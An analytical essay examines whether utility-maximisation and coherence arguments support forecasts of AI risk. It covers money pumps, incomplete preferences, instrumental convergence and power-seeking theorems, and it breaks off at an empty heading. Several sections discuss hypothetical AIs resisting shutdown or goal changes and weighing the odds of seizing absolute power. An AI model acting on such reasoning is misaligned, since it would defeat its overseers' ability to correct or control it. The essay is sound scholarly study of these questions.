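# Utility Maximisation as a Model of AI Risk, and Markets and Firms as Optimisers

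## What it means to call a system an optimiser

Utility maximisation is a model of choice in which an agent gives each possible outcome a number and takes the action with the highest average number. Economists use the model to describe consumers, investors and firms. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to predict how a very capable machine would act. They argue that such a machine will maximise a fixed objective that leaves out much of what people value, and that its success will therefore be a disaster for people. A related claim is that markets and firms are existing examples of maximisers, and that they maximise profit or purchasing power when they ought to maximise human welfare.

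Both claims describe their subject as an optimiser, a word people apply to things as different as a thermostat, a chess program and a price system. Whether either claim holds depends partly on which kind of optimiser it refers to.

### Objective, utility and expected utility

An objective is whatever a system's behaviour is said to increase or decrease. A designer may have specified it, the system may have acquired it in training, or an observer may only infer it from outside. An objective does not determine behaviour by itself. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) sets out the usual form of an optimisation problem: a function to maximise, variables the agent can set, and constraints on their values. For a firm, these might be profit, its prices and wages, and the law.

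A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes *o*, each weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × u(*o*)

An expected-utility maximiser picks the action for which this sum is highest.

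Suppose an agent that maximises expected utility can have either a sure £50 or a gamble that pays £100 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise. If its utility equals the amount of money, the £50 has a utility of 50 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 = 60, so the agent gambles. If its utility is the square root of the amount, the £50 has a utility of √50, about 7.07, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.6 × √100 = 6, so the agent takes the £50. With this second utility function, the agent would give up the gamble for any sure sum above £36, because √36 = 6.

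Both agents face the same facts, agree on the probabilities, and maximise expected utility. They differ only in how quickly extra money loses value for them. Knowing only that an agent maximises expected utility therefore doesn't rule out either choice. To predict which one it will make, we also need to know its utility function.

In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the idea of maximising expected value to the seventeenth-century theologian Antoine Arnauld. He credits the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli with replacing money with utility, an inner quantity. In the twentieth century, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

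### Three senses of "optimiser"

In the broad sense, an optimiser is a system that reliably moves the world towards outcomes that rank high on some objective, from many starting points. The essay *The ground of optimization* puts this in physical terms, defining an optimising system as one that tends to evolve from a wide range of starting states towards a small set of target states, despite disturbances. A team building a house is such a system, since the builders will put a wall back up if a storm knocks it down. This definition covers only the system's behaviour, and uses of the term differ on what has to produce that behaviour.

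*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses "optimiser" in the narrowest sense, only for systems that search through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. Planning algorithms qualify, and so does the learning algorithm that adjusts a neural network's parameters to improve its score in training. On this definition, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, so observing its outward behaviour is not enough to tell.

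Selection can also produce things that seem to act with a purpose but do no searching themselves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, because a person did the optimising, by searching through possible designs for one that would. To a first approximation, evolution selects organisms for the spread of their genes, yet most organisms, including plants, only follow heuristics that selection has favoured. Humans do search and plan, but mostly for ends other than spreading their genes, and some decide to have no children. Training selects among neural networks and competition selects among firms, but selection for some quantity doesn't establish that the surviving networks or firms pursue it.

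Selection also does not guarantee that the survivors are close to the best possible. In *Optimization principles, revisited*, the physicist William Bialek (2026) says that anyone who claims living systems "maximise X" must define X exactly, explain what constraints keep X from growing without limit, make predictions that independent experiments can test, and ideally measure X and compare it with the theoretical maximum.

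His classic example is the insect eye, which has many small lenses. Smaller lenses give more pixels, each covering an angle of about *d*/*R* for lenses of width *d* on a head of radius *R*. But smaller lenses also blur the image more through diffraction, by an angle of about λ/*d*, where λ is the wavelength of light. The best compromise makes the two angles equal, at *d* ≈ √(λ*R*). Horace Barlow measured insects of many sizes in a Cambridge museum and found that lens size grows with the square root of head size, as this predicts. The claim has no adjustable parameters, and his measurements could have contradicted it.

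Bialek adds that the problem must be hard, because if random mechanisms also score well on X, "maximises X" predicts very little. In a well-known attack on optimisation arguments in biology, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every feature serves a function. Bialek reads their attack as a similar caution rather than a refutation. The same caution applies to claims about what a neural network or a market maximises.

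In the loosest sense, to call a system an "optimiser" is to use an as-if model, which predicts the system's behaviour by supposing it has an objective, without claiming that the system represents one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed this idea in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using the example of a chess computer. An opponent could in principle predict the computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but for a good machine both methods would take far too long. The practical method is to assume that the computer has the goal of winning, work out the best move, and expect that move. Dennett calls the choice of method pragmatic, and the opponent can make it without deciding whether the computer really has desires. The method fails wherever the design has a weakness that a perfectly rational player would lack.

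As-if objectives are easy to assign. In a later essay, *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) extends the method to thermostats, and even to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. Hubinger and colleagues note that one can credit any object with an objective by assigning a score of 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. A bottle cap, for example, would count as maximising such an objective.

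An as-if model must therefore be justified by how well it predicts. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a commentary on Dennett, attributes to him the view that no observer-independent fact settles whether a system is an agent, but that how well the agent model predicts the system for a given observer is an objective matter. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) warns that attempts to infer what a system computes often presuppose an objective, and that most systems nobody constructed offer none to rely on.

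### What a forecast needs and what a description needs

An as-if model that fits a system's past behaviour is enough to describe how the system usually behaves, but it gives little assurance about situations that nobody has yet observed. A forecast of danger from AI needs that assurance because the danger lies in such situations, for example when a machine is far more powerful than its predecessors or its operators are trying to switch it off.

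A thermostat is at the lower limit of what could be called an optimiser. We can predict when the boiler will come on by treating the thermostat as if it aimed at a set temperature. But if the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps sending the same signal and does nothing else to warm the room. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace 2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) puts the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. Towards the other end is a system that would rebuild the house, buy research and found a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace calls the systems in between "pseudo-agents" because they push towards a goal but don't take every effective opportunity to advance it. Exact utility maximisation is computationally intractable, so every physical system falls short of the far end, and how far short is an empirical question.

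A chess program searches through sequences of moves, scores the positions they lead to and plays the most promising move. An observer can therefore be confident that it will respond well to an unfamiliar opening without knowing which move it will play. But the search covers only moves on the board, so even a very strong ordinary chess program has no way to stop someone from unplugging it.

The forecast of danger thus depends on the system having both search, or some other mechanism that finds new routes to the same outcomes, and an objective that extends to the world outside its task. Hubinger and colleagues are likewise particularly concerned about optimisers whose objectives and search procedures generalise to the real world. They concede that it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for pursuing an objective coherently. A system without explicit search might therefore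 also be dangerous, but the evidence would have to come from its behaviour across many circumstances.

A price system can coordinate people without anyone computing a total for the whole market. When frost destroys part of a coffee crop, the price rises, some people drink less coffee, and growers elsewhere plant more, each knowing something about their own costs and wants. An economist may still find that the result is what a planner maximising some total would have chosen. Describing the price system as if it were maximising that total is useful if it predicts who ends up with the coffee, but it gives no reason to expect the system to resist a tax or rationing. Particular firms may well resist, but they would be searching for ways to meet their own objectives.

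The weaker sense is enough for much of the claim about markets. If the price of coffee leaves out the damage that growers do to a river, the people downstream suffer whether or not anything in the market represents an objective. The argument that markets will outmanoeuvre attempts to correct them, as a misaligned machine would, requires the stronger sense.

### Where the two claims come from

The best-known example of a dangerous maximiser comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). Bostrom argues that a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not share human motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Well-meaning programmers might give it such a goal by mistake, and it would then turn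 first the earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories. It would also resist any change to its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it had a different one.

Bostrom says this last step depends on the machine having a definite goal structure with a clearly identified top goal. Humans, with their competing drives, may have no top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them. He considers such a structure desirable in a machine because a friendly top goal would be as stable as a harmful one. He also denies that corporations are superintelligences, arguing that they lack the integration of a single intellect and perform much worse than one person in many fields. Any comparison between firms and advanced AI has to account for that difference.

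Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the argument more general by claiming that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that persist unless something explicitly counteracts them. His standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible and gives no negative weight to anything else, including murder. Unlike an ordinary chess program, this robot compares whole futures, and it wins no more games in a future where someone has unplugged it. Staying switched on therefore becomes an instrumental goal, one worth pursuing because it helps with other goals. In a talk on the 2008 paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) also gave a reason to expect maximisers. He argued that a system able to modify itself would have an incentive to remove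 its inconsistencies, and that the limit of this process is a rational economic agent.

Russell traces the problem to how engineers build AI. In what he calls the standard model, "we define the objectives and the machine does the rest". Engineers give a route planner a cost function to minimise, and a reinforcement-learning system a reward to accumulate. This works on a simulated Go board, where the designers can state the objective completely, but Russell argues that they almost certainly cannot do so in the wider world. He also argues that a highly competent machine with a faulty objective is enough to cause catastrophe, even if it isn't conscious and no goals arise in it spontaneously.

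The market comparison comes from economics, which has long treated consumers and firms as maximisers. Writers such as LaCroix and Bengio have since connected it with AI by comparing corporations that seek profit within the law to learning systems that seek reward under constraints.

### The steps behind each claim

Grace condenses the AI argument into three propositions: superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed, the outcomes they pursue will probably be about as bad for people as an empty universe, and such systems will be capable of taking control of the future. "Goal-directed" here has to mean consistently doing what makes certain outcomes more likely, across varied circumstances. Written out more fully, the argument needs all of the following:

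1. The choices of a very capable system are consistent enough for one utility function to reproduce them, and that function concerns the state of the world at large.
2. The methods by which people actually build AI produce systems of this kind.
3. The objective omits or misstates things that people value.
4. Strong pursuit of the objective damages what it omits. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gives the usual reason, that an optimiser will often push variables missing from its objective to extreme values.
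5. The system gains by acquiring resources and by preventing people from correcting it.
6. It is capable enough to succeed against their opposition.

The claim about markets and firms needs a different set:

1. Someone can name in advance the quantity that competitive prices, or the decisions of firms, maximise.
2. Real markets and firms come close to that maximum, although real competition is imperfect and managers have aims of their own.
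3. The quantity departs from welfare, for instance because it counts people's wants in proportion to their money, or because it omits externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on people outside a transaction.
4. The resulting harm comes from successful maximisation. Monopoly or plain error can also do harm, but in those cases the market has failed to reach the maximum.
5. If the comparison with AI is to support forecasts, markets or firms must also keep pursuing the quantity by new routes when laws and taxes close the old ones.

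## From consistent choices to a utility function

The argument for AI risk depends on a very capable system choosing so consistently that one utility function could reproduce its choices. Defenders of the argument usually use a theorem to link consistent preferences with expected utility, then argue that a capable agent would be consistent because it would otherwise lose things it wants.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

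Von Neumann and Morgenstern considered an agent that chooses between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with a probability of 1. Their theorem concerns agents whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. It prefers one of them, or it is indifferent, which means that it ranks them exactly equal.
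2. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
3. Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble with X as one of the prizes to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
4. Continuity: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when Z is unlikely enough, and will keep Y when X is unlikely enough.

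An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function.

Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. We can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. The axioms guarantee that the agent is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise. If that probability is 70%, B has a utility of 0.7. Independence lets us substitute this gamble for B wherever B appears. The agent is therefore indifferent between a 50% chance of B and a 35% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases, and it would prefer a 40% chance of A to either. The scale is arbitrary, since the agent would make the same choices if we doubled every utility or added a million to each.

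People often break the independence axiom. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer £1 million for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of £5 million, an 89% chance of £1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of £5 million to an 11% chance of £1 million. The two choices differ only in the result of an 89% chance that both options share, which is £1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. A shared part can't affect the ranking under independence, so no utility function over amounts of money fits both preferences.

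The theorem shows what follows if an agent satisfies the axioms. It doesn't establish that any real agent satisfies them, or that an agent that does so calculates expected utilities. It also doesn't limit what the agent values, so an agent that wants a paperclip factory and one that wants a quiet garden can both satisfy the axioms. Claims about exploitation or loss come from a different kind of argument.

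### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and £1, then B in exchange for C and £1, then A in exchange for B and £1. The agent accepts each offer, so it ends up with A again and is £3 poorer. No utility function fits its preferences, because A would need a higher utility than B, B a higher utility than C, and C a higher utility than A.

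Philosophers call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses such cases to argue about what rationality requires. In these arguments, an otherwise rational agent that violates some requirement ends up paying for what it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance which choices it would face.

The loss gives the agent a reason to break the cycle, but it doesn't determine which ranking should replace it. There are six ways to rank three goods from best to worst, and any of them would stop the money pump. The argument also assumes that the agent cares about the money and evaluates the goods in the same way at each swap.

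### Why capable agents might look like maximisers

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky builds on money pumps to argue that an agent whose choices fit no consistent set of values is wasting something it wants. In one example, a hospital administrator has a fixed budget and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant would save one child for $1,000,000, while a dialysis machine would save three people for $100,000. An administrator who buys the transplant and turns down the machine could have saved two more people and had $900,000 left over.

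If no such rearrangement would save more lives, an observer can find a single price per life that fits the administrator's decisions, leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget. He may never have thought of a price and may find the idea offensive. As Yudkowsky points out, the argument shows only that his behaviour fits one. The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things, whose trades must fit consistent relative values. Yudkowsky also argues that an agent that avoids waste under uncertainty must behave as if it weighted those values by probabilities.

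*Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on the technical explanation website Arbital, applies this to AI. It argues that strong and general optimisation should remove any wasteful inconsistency that takes so little computation to find that humans could predict it. If we could predict that a much more capable system was about to pay to end up back where it started, the system, or whatever process improved it, could presumably detect this too.

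Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but argues that people couldn't spot the remaining failures of a mind much more capable than their own. It would therefore still make sense for them to model it as coherent. This is an as-if model, based on how the system would look from outside.

### Whether every agent is a maximiser

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that this conclusion places no limit on behaviour. Call the agent's rule for acting its policy, and let *h* be everything that has happened so far. We can define

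U(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and any other policy would score less. A robot that only twitches maximises a function of this kind, and so does an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". Neither pursues anything in the ordinary sense, and it is hard to see how anyone could exploit them. Hubinger and colleagues' point about the bottle cap therefore applies to agents of any intelligence.

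Whether an agent wastes money by paying for a cycle of trades depends on what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is what the agent holds at the end, an agent that pays £3 to get A back has wasted its money. But if an outcome is a whole history, "keeping A" and "getting A back after three swaps" are different outcomes, and the agent may think the second is worth £3. Grace (2021) points out in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been money-pumped by the airline.

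If outcomes are defined as histories, the claim that an AI will maximise expected utility is compatible with anything it might do, including things that harm nobody. Shah objects to restricting the utility function to momentary states of the world, because such functions leave out much of what we might care about and we have no reason to assume an AI would have one. He disputes only the inference from intelligence to goals. He thinks a system that explicitly represents a utility function would usually be goal-directed, because the function must be fairly simple, and he treats whether people will build goal-directed systems as a separate question.

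One reply is to apply the theorem only to agents that we already know pursue outcomes in the world. The coherence arguments then give us a reason to model these agents as expected-utility maximisers, even though they gave us no reason to think the agents had goals. Shah's objection does not undermine this use. But the model still predicts little until we add assumptions about which outcomes an agent wants, and how far into the future and how widely across the world its wants extend.

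Grace makes a stronger reply. She accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviour more likely. An observer can always invent preferences that would justify what a system does, but the system's own preferences may be different, and may conflict with each other.

In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for less than the original $5 membership offered. The assistant may have wanted exactly this sequence. But if its internal workings favour gym access and saving money, but weigh them inconsistently from one comparison to the next, it has a reason to change its policy, and the change will show in its behaviour.

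Such pressure could also act through designers who correct the system, or through competition with more consistent systems. Grace expects the resulting system to resemble the original, with less internal conflict. A system that would trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one might settle on twelve, and would be far less likely to come to prefer one exact sequence of trades. She also expects more coherent systems to be more goal-directed on average, because a system that works for an outcome one day and against it the next wastes effort.

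Grace does not claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still give inconsistent answers in Allais's case after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary also by Grace, lists conditions that probably have to hold before a system corrects itself without outside help. The system must be able to detect the inconsistency and change its own preferences. The likely loss must be large enough to matter to it, and it must respond by becoming more coherent. It might instead conclude that losing money is good, since each exchange that led to the loss was good.

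Grace's reply also depends on internal preferences that exist separately from behaviour. Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, had argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019) that Shah was broadly right, though the issue was more complex than Shah made out. Ngo later lost confidence in his own two definitions, but not in his broad argument. Grace also has difficulty with definitions. She admits that it isn't clear when part of a system counts as a preference, and suggests that it might depend on whether that part tends to produce actions favouring certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But that is a test of behaviour, and Shah's objection began with how easy it is to read preferences into behaviour.

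Nobody has yet given a general account of what makes a neural network or a person a coherent maximiser without counting every system as one. I don't think this defeats Grace's argument. The gym example makes sense without such an account, and engineers can sometimes find two parts of a system working against each other. But the pressure towards coherence is harder to establish in systems that don't already look goal-directed, which is where the argument most needs it.

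### Preferences with gaps

*There are no coherence theorems*, a 2023 paper by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes an earlier step in the argument. Writers on AI often cite theorems that they say prove an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies if it doesn't maximise expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. Thornley examines the cited theorems and argues that none of them proves the claim.

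The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and similar results by Leonard Savage, and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, derive a utility function from axioms but contain nothing about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which describe sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects expected utility with avoiding dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistaken claim to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, which he argues overlooked completeness.

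In a comment on the post, Shah offered a small theorem. If an agent has a price it would pay to move between any two situations, and no series of moves can bring it back to the start with a net loss, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but replied that it rules out only cycles, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem needs full transitivity, which also covers ties. Shah's setup also assumes completeness, since it gives the agent a price for every pair. Shah found Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem odd, and argued that a summary in ordinary English need not list every assumption. They agreed on nearly all of the mathematics, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or merely left out a condition.

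That condition matters because an agent can lack a preference between two options without ranking them equal. In Thornley's example, someone may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after we add a dollar to the egg. If they had ranked the egg and the album equal, they would prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. They have a gap in their preferences, which are therefore incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because the album would need the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with the dollar, even though they prefer the egg with the dollar to the egg alone.

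Such an agent seems open to exploitation. Let A+ be the egg with the dollar, A the egg alone, and B the album. The agent starts with A+. It doesn't prefer A+ to B, so it may trade A+ for B. It doesn't prefer B to A either, so it may then trade B for A. If it makes both trades, it has lost a dollar and gained nothing.

At each swap, though, the agent could have refused without going against its preferences. Thornley proposes that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A+ when it chose B, and A is worse than A+, so it refuses the second swap and keeps the album. It loses nothing and still has no ranking between the egg and the album.

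The rule never forces an agent to choose an option it likes less than another on offer if the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows all the coming offers and can plan ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule forbids Y because Y is worse than X, which leaves Z. If Z were worse than Y, then by transitivity Z would also be worse than X. Both options would be worse than X, so an agent that had looked ahead would have taken X and avoided this choice.

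As these assumptions show, the rule requires the agent to remember what it has turned down, and it makes the agent's choices depend on its past. An agent that gave up A+ for the album must later refuse A, while an agent with the same preferences that gave up only A may take it back. The agent also needs foresight. If it unexpectedly loses the album, every remaining option may be worse than the A+ it gave up, and the rule would then forbid them all.

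As worded, the rule also takes only past choices into account. Suppose the agent holds A and can get A+ only by first swapping A for B. It has no preference between A and B, so it may decline the swap and end with A (the egg) when it could have had A+ (the egg and the dollar). To avoid this, it would have to compare whole plans in advance and discard any with a worse result than another. It could do so without filling the gap in its preferences, since a plan that ends with A+ and one that ends with B would both remain acceptable. But comparing plans takes computation, and in a complicated world the agent can't list them all.

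Gustafsson disagrees and argues that rational agents must satisfy all the axioms, including completeness. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's money pump for completeness works only if the agent doesn't follow a rule like the one above, and that the money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness. Even if Gustafsson is right about ideally rational agents, it doesn't follow that machines will behave like them.

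Other critics argue that an agent following the rule comes to look as if it has complete preferences. After it has swapped A+ for the album and refused the egg, an observer could say that it ranks the album equal to A+ and above A. That ranking fits this history but not the other one, where the agent gave up A for the album and might take A back, so no single ranking of the three items covers both. A more practical challenge is to describe a very capable and useful system with such gaps, which Thornley's argument doesn't do. It shows that an agent with gaps can avoid money pumps, but not that training or design would produce such an agent. A group whose members must all agree to each trade can also avoid exploitation without having a utility function.

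### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Even if a system has complete preferences, money pumps still don't establish all four axioms, because the case for continuity involves no guaranteed loss. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would rather keep B than accept any gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and the same penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Each payment removes a risk the agent cares about, though paying may seem unreasonable. An AI that treated infinite suffering as infinitely bad might behave this way.

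A capable system also may not remove every inconsistency that someone could exploit in theory. To run a money pump, an adversary must know the agent's preferences, control the relevant goods and want to cheat it. Such an adversary often has easier methods, such as lying, using better information or threatening force, which work even on agents with perfectly coherent preferences. Many company boards decide by majority vote despite heavy competitive pressure. If one member ranks three plans XYZ, another YZX and the third ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies survive this, presumably because people rarely exploit it or because voting has other advantages.

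Full coherence also takes a lot of computation, which might help the system more if it went into better forecasts. An AI with circular preferences that designs a consistent successor must also leave out one of its own preferences, and the successor may then pay for a swap that the original considers a change for the worse. Consistency is still possible, but these drawbacks make it likely that a system would be consistent mainly in common situations and in those where inconsistency would lose it a lot.

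### The version that survives

The argument fails in its strong version, which holds that any sufficiently intelligent system must act as a maximiser in some sense that makes it dangerous. If the utility function can be anything, every system counts as a maximiser, so being one does not imply danger. If the function must concern states of the world, the theorem gives no reason to expect a system to have one.

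A conditional version of the argument still holds. If a system already has preferences about outcomes in the world, and it or its designers can notice and correct the waste caused by conflicts between those preferences, it will tend to become more consistent where the waste is large. An expected-utility model should predict its behaviour fairly well in those situations. The system may still have gaps in its preferences and remain inconsistent in situations it rarely meets. How consistent current language models are is an empirical question.

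The conditional version assumes that the system cares about outcomes, and that assumption needs support from how people build AI. For example, training that grades a system on later results would penalise it for paying to end up back where it started. This is a substantial reason to expect preferences about outcomes, but it depends on what the training rewards and what the system learns from it, and the axioms don't determine either.

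## From a fixed objective to the pursuit of power

Suppose a capable AI has consistent preferences about outcomes in the world, but nobody knows what those preferences are. Omohundro and Bostrom argue that we can still predict part of its behaviour, because agents with very different objectives have reason to use the same means. If those means include taking control from people, a very capable AI could be dangerous under most objectives, including those unrelated to people.

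### Why different objectives recommend the same means

An AI trying to prove a theorem, one protecting a forest and one running a delivery network could each do more with extra money, energy and computing power. Each will usually achieve less of its goal if someone switches it off, as with Omohundro's chess robot, or changes its objective, as with Bostrom's paperclip maker. This is true even if none of them values wealth, survival or a stable objective for its own sake.

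In a 2012 paper, Bostrom calls such means convergent because they would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. In *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, Fourie (2025) finds other candidates in the literature, including self-improvement and the perfection of technology.

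There are exceptions. An AI has little reason to stay switched on if it expects a better successor to take over the same objective. An AI with a small task needs few resources, although Bostrom argues that even a limited target may give it a reason to acquire more. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) recounts the example of an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips. It can never be certain that it has counted correctly, so it could always use more resources to check. But the benefit of another check soon becomes tiny, so the AI would take those resources only if doing so had almost no downside.

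### The power-seeking theorems

In the simplest formal case, an agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a single end state, such as being switched off. The other keeps three end states open, and the agent can later pick whichever it likes best. We don't know the agent's utility function, so we draw the four utilities independently from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to be the best of the four, so the probability that the best one is among the three the second action keeps open is 3/4. If the second action kept 99 end states open, the probability would be 99/100.

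The same figure holds even if the utilities aren't drawn independently, as long as every way of assigning them to the end states is equally likely. Suppose we know that the utilities are 10, 5, 2 and 0, but not which end state has which. There are 24 ways to assign them. The single end state gets the 10 in 6 of these, and keeping the options open is better in the other 18.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove more general results of this kind. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them with fixed probabilities, and a reward for each state. A reward counts for less the later it comes, by a factor γ for each step. An optimal policy is one that earns the highest possible discounted total. They define the power of a state *s* as

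POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V\*(*s*) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can earn starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s*, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect where it already is. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the factor in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state with no way out has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

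Turner and colleagues then compare two actions that open up separate regions of the environment. Suppose that relabelling states would turn the options in the smaller region into some of the options in the larger one. Then, for any reward function, at least as many ways of reassigning its rewards among the states make it optimal to enter the larger region as make it optimal to enter the smaller one. This is what they mean by saying that optimal policies "tend" to keep options open.

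A similar result applies to shutdown. An agent that is shut down usually can't reach any other state, while one that stays on can reach many states where it could remain. Policies that maximise long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive over dying immediately, even though most of them don't resemble the game's score.

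These theorems concern optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, but they expect their main conclusions to still apply. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, extends the results to many decision-making procedures that are not optimal, if changing a parameter such as the reward function can redirect them towards different outcomes. The prediction in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies to a trained system only to the extent that the policy it learns optimises the reward function used in its training.

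The theorems also treat every reassignment of rewards as equally likely, but designers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. The theorems also don't establish that an agent will take power from anyone else. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

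### Tarsney's definitions and their limits

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney aims for a result that doesn't depend on this model of reward. He considers an expected-utility maximiser that makes a series of choices leading to one of at least three final outcomes. He draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, so that swapping their utilities doesn't change the probabilities. It must not rule out any range of utility functions in advance. And the agent must almost certainly care which outcome occurs.

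Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes. He gives four precise definitions of "wider" and works out how a random agent would choose between two options.

| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent chooses X |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | more often than Y |
| every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the range that X offers, so X allows a small change to it in any direction | almost certainly |
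| X offers every lottery in Y after a relabelling of the outcomes, and others too | at least as often as Y |
| every lottery in Y, after such a relabelling, lies strictly inside the range that X offers | more often than Y |

Staying switched on usually counts as having more power under these definitions. An agent that is switched off can't affect anything, so it faces a single lottery. If it stays on, it could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. Free information has a similar advantage, since the agent can always ignore it and act as it would have without it.

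Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that the options in such choices cannot always be ranked by power. In a three-outcome version of his example, one option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The other option lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

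An agent that gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0 prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the others 0 prefers to raise the probability of the good outcome, which gives an expected utility of 3/5 rather than 1/2. To predict which option a random agent will choose, we need to know which kind of utility function is more common, and Tarsney's three conditions don't determine that.

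The results are more useful when an agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected-utility maximiser ranks any other position above that one, and nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. But whether the agent will try to get it depends on the risks. Suppose that absolute power has a utility of 1 for an AI, a failed attempt 0, and continued cooperation with people 0.9. The AI will try to seize power only if its chance of success is above 90%. If cooperation has a utility of only 0.2, a chance above 20% is enough.

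Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal has some truth but may predict little. It predicts most about AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about how an AI will behave in a world with many rivals, where nobody can come close to such power and seeking it is very risky. He doesn't argue that real AIs will have random objectives, or that aligning them with human values will be difficult.

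### From useful to catastrophic

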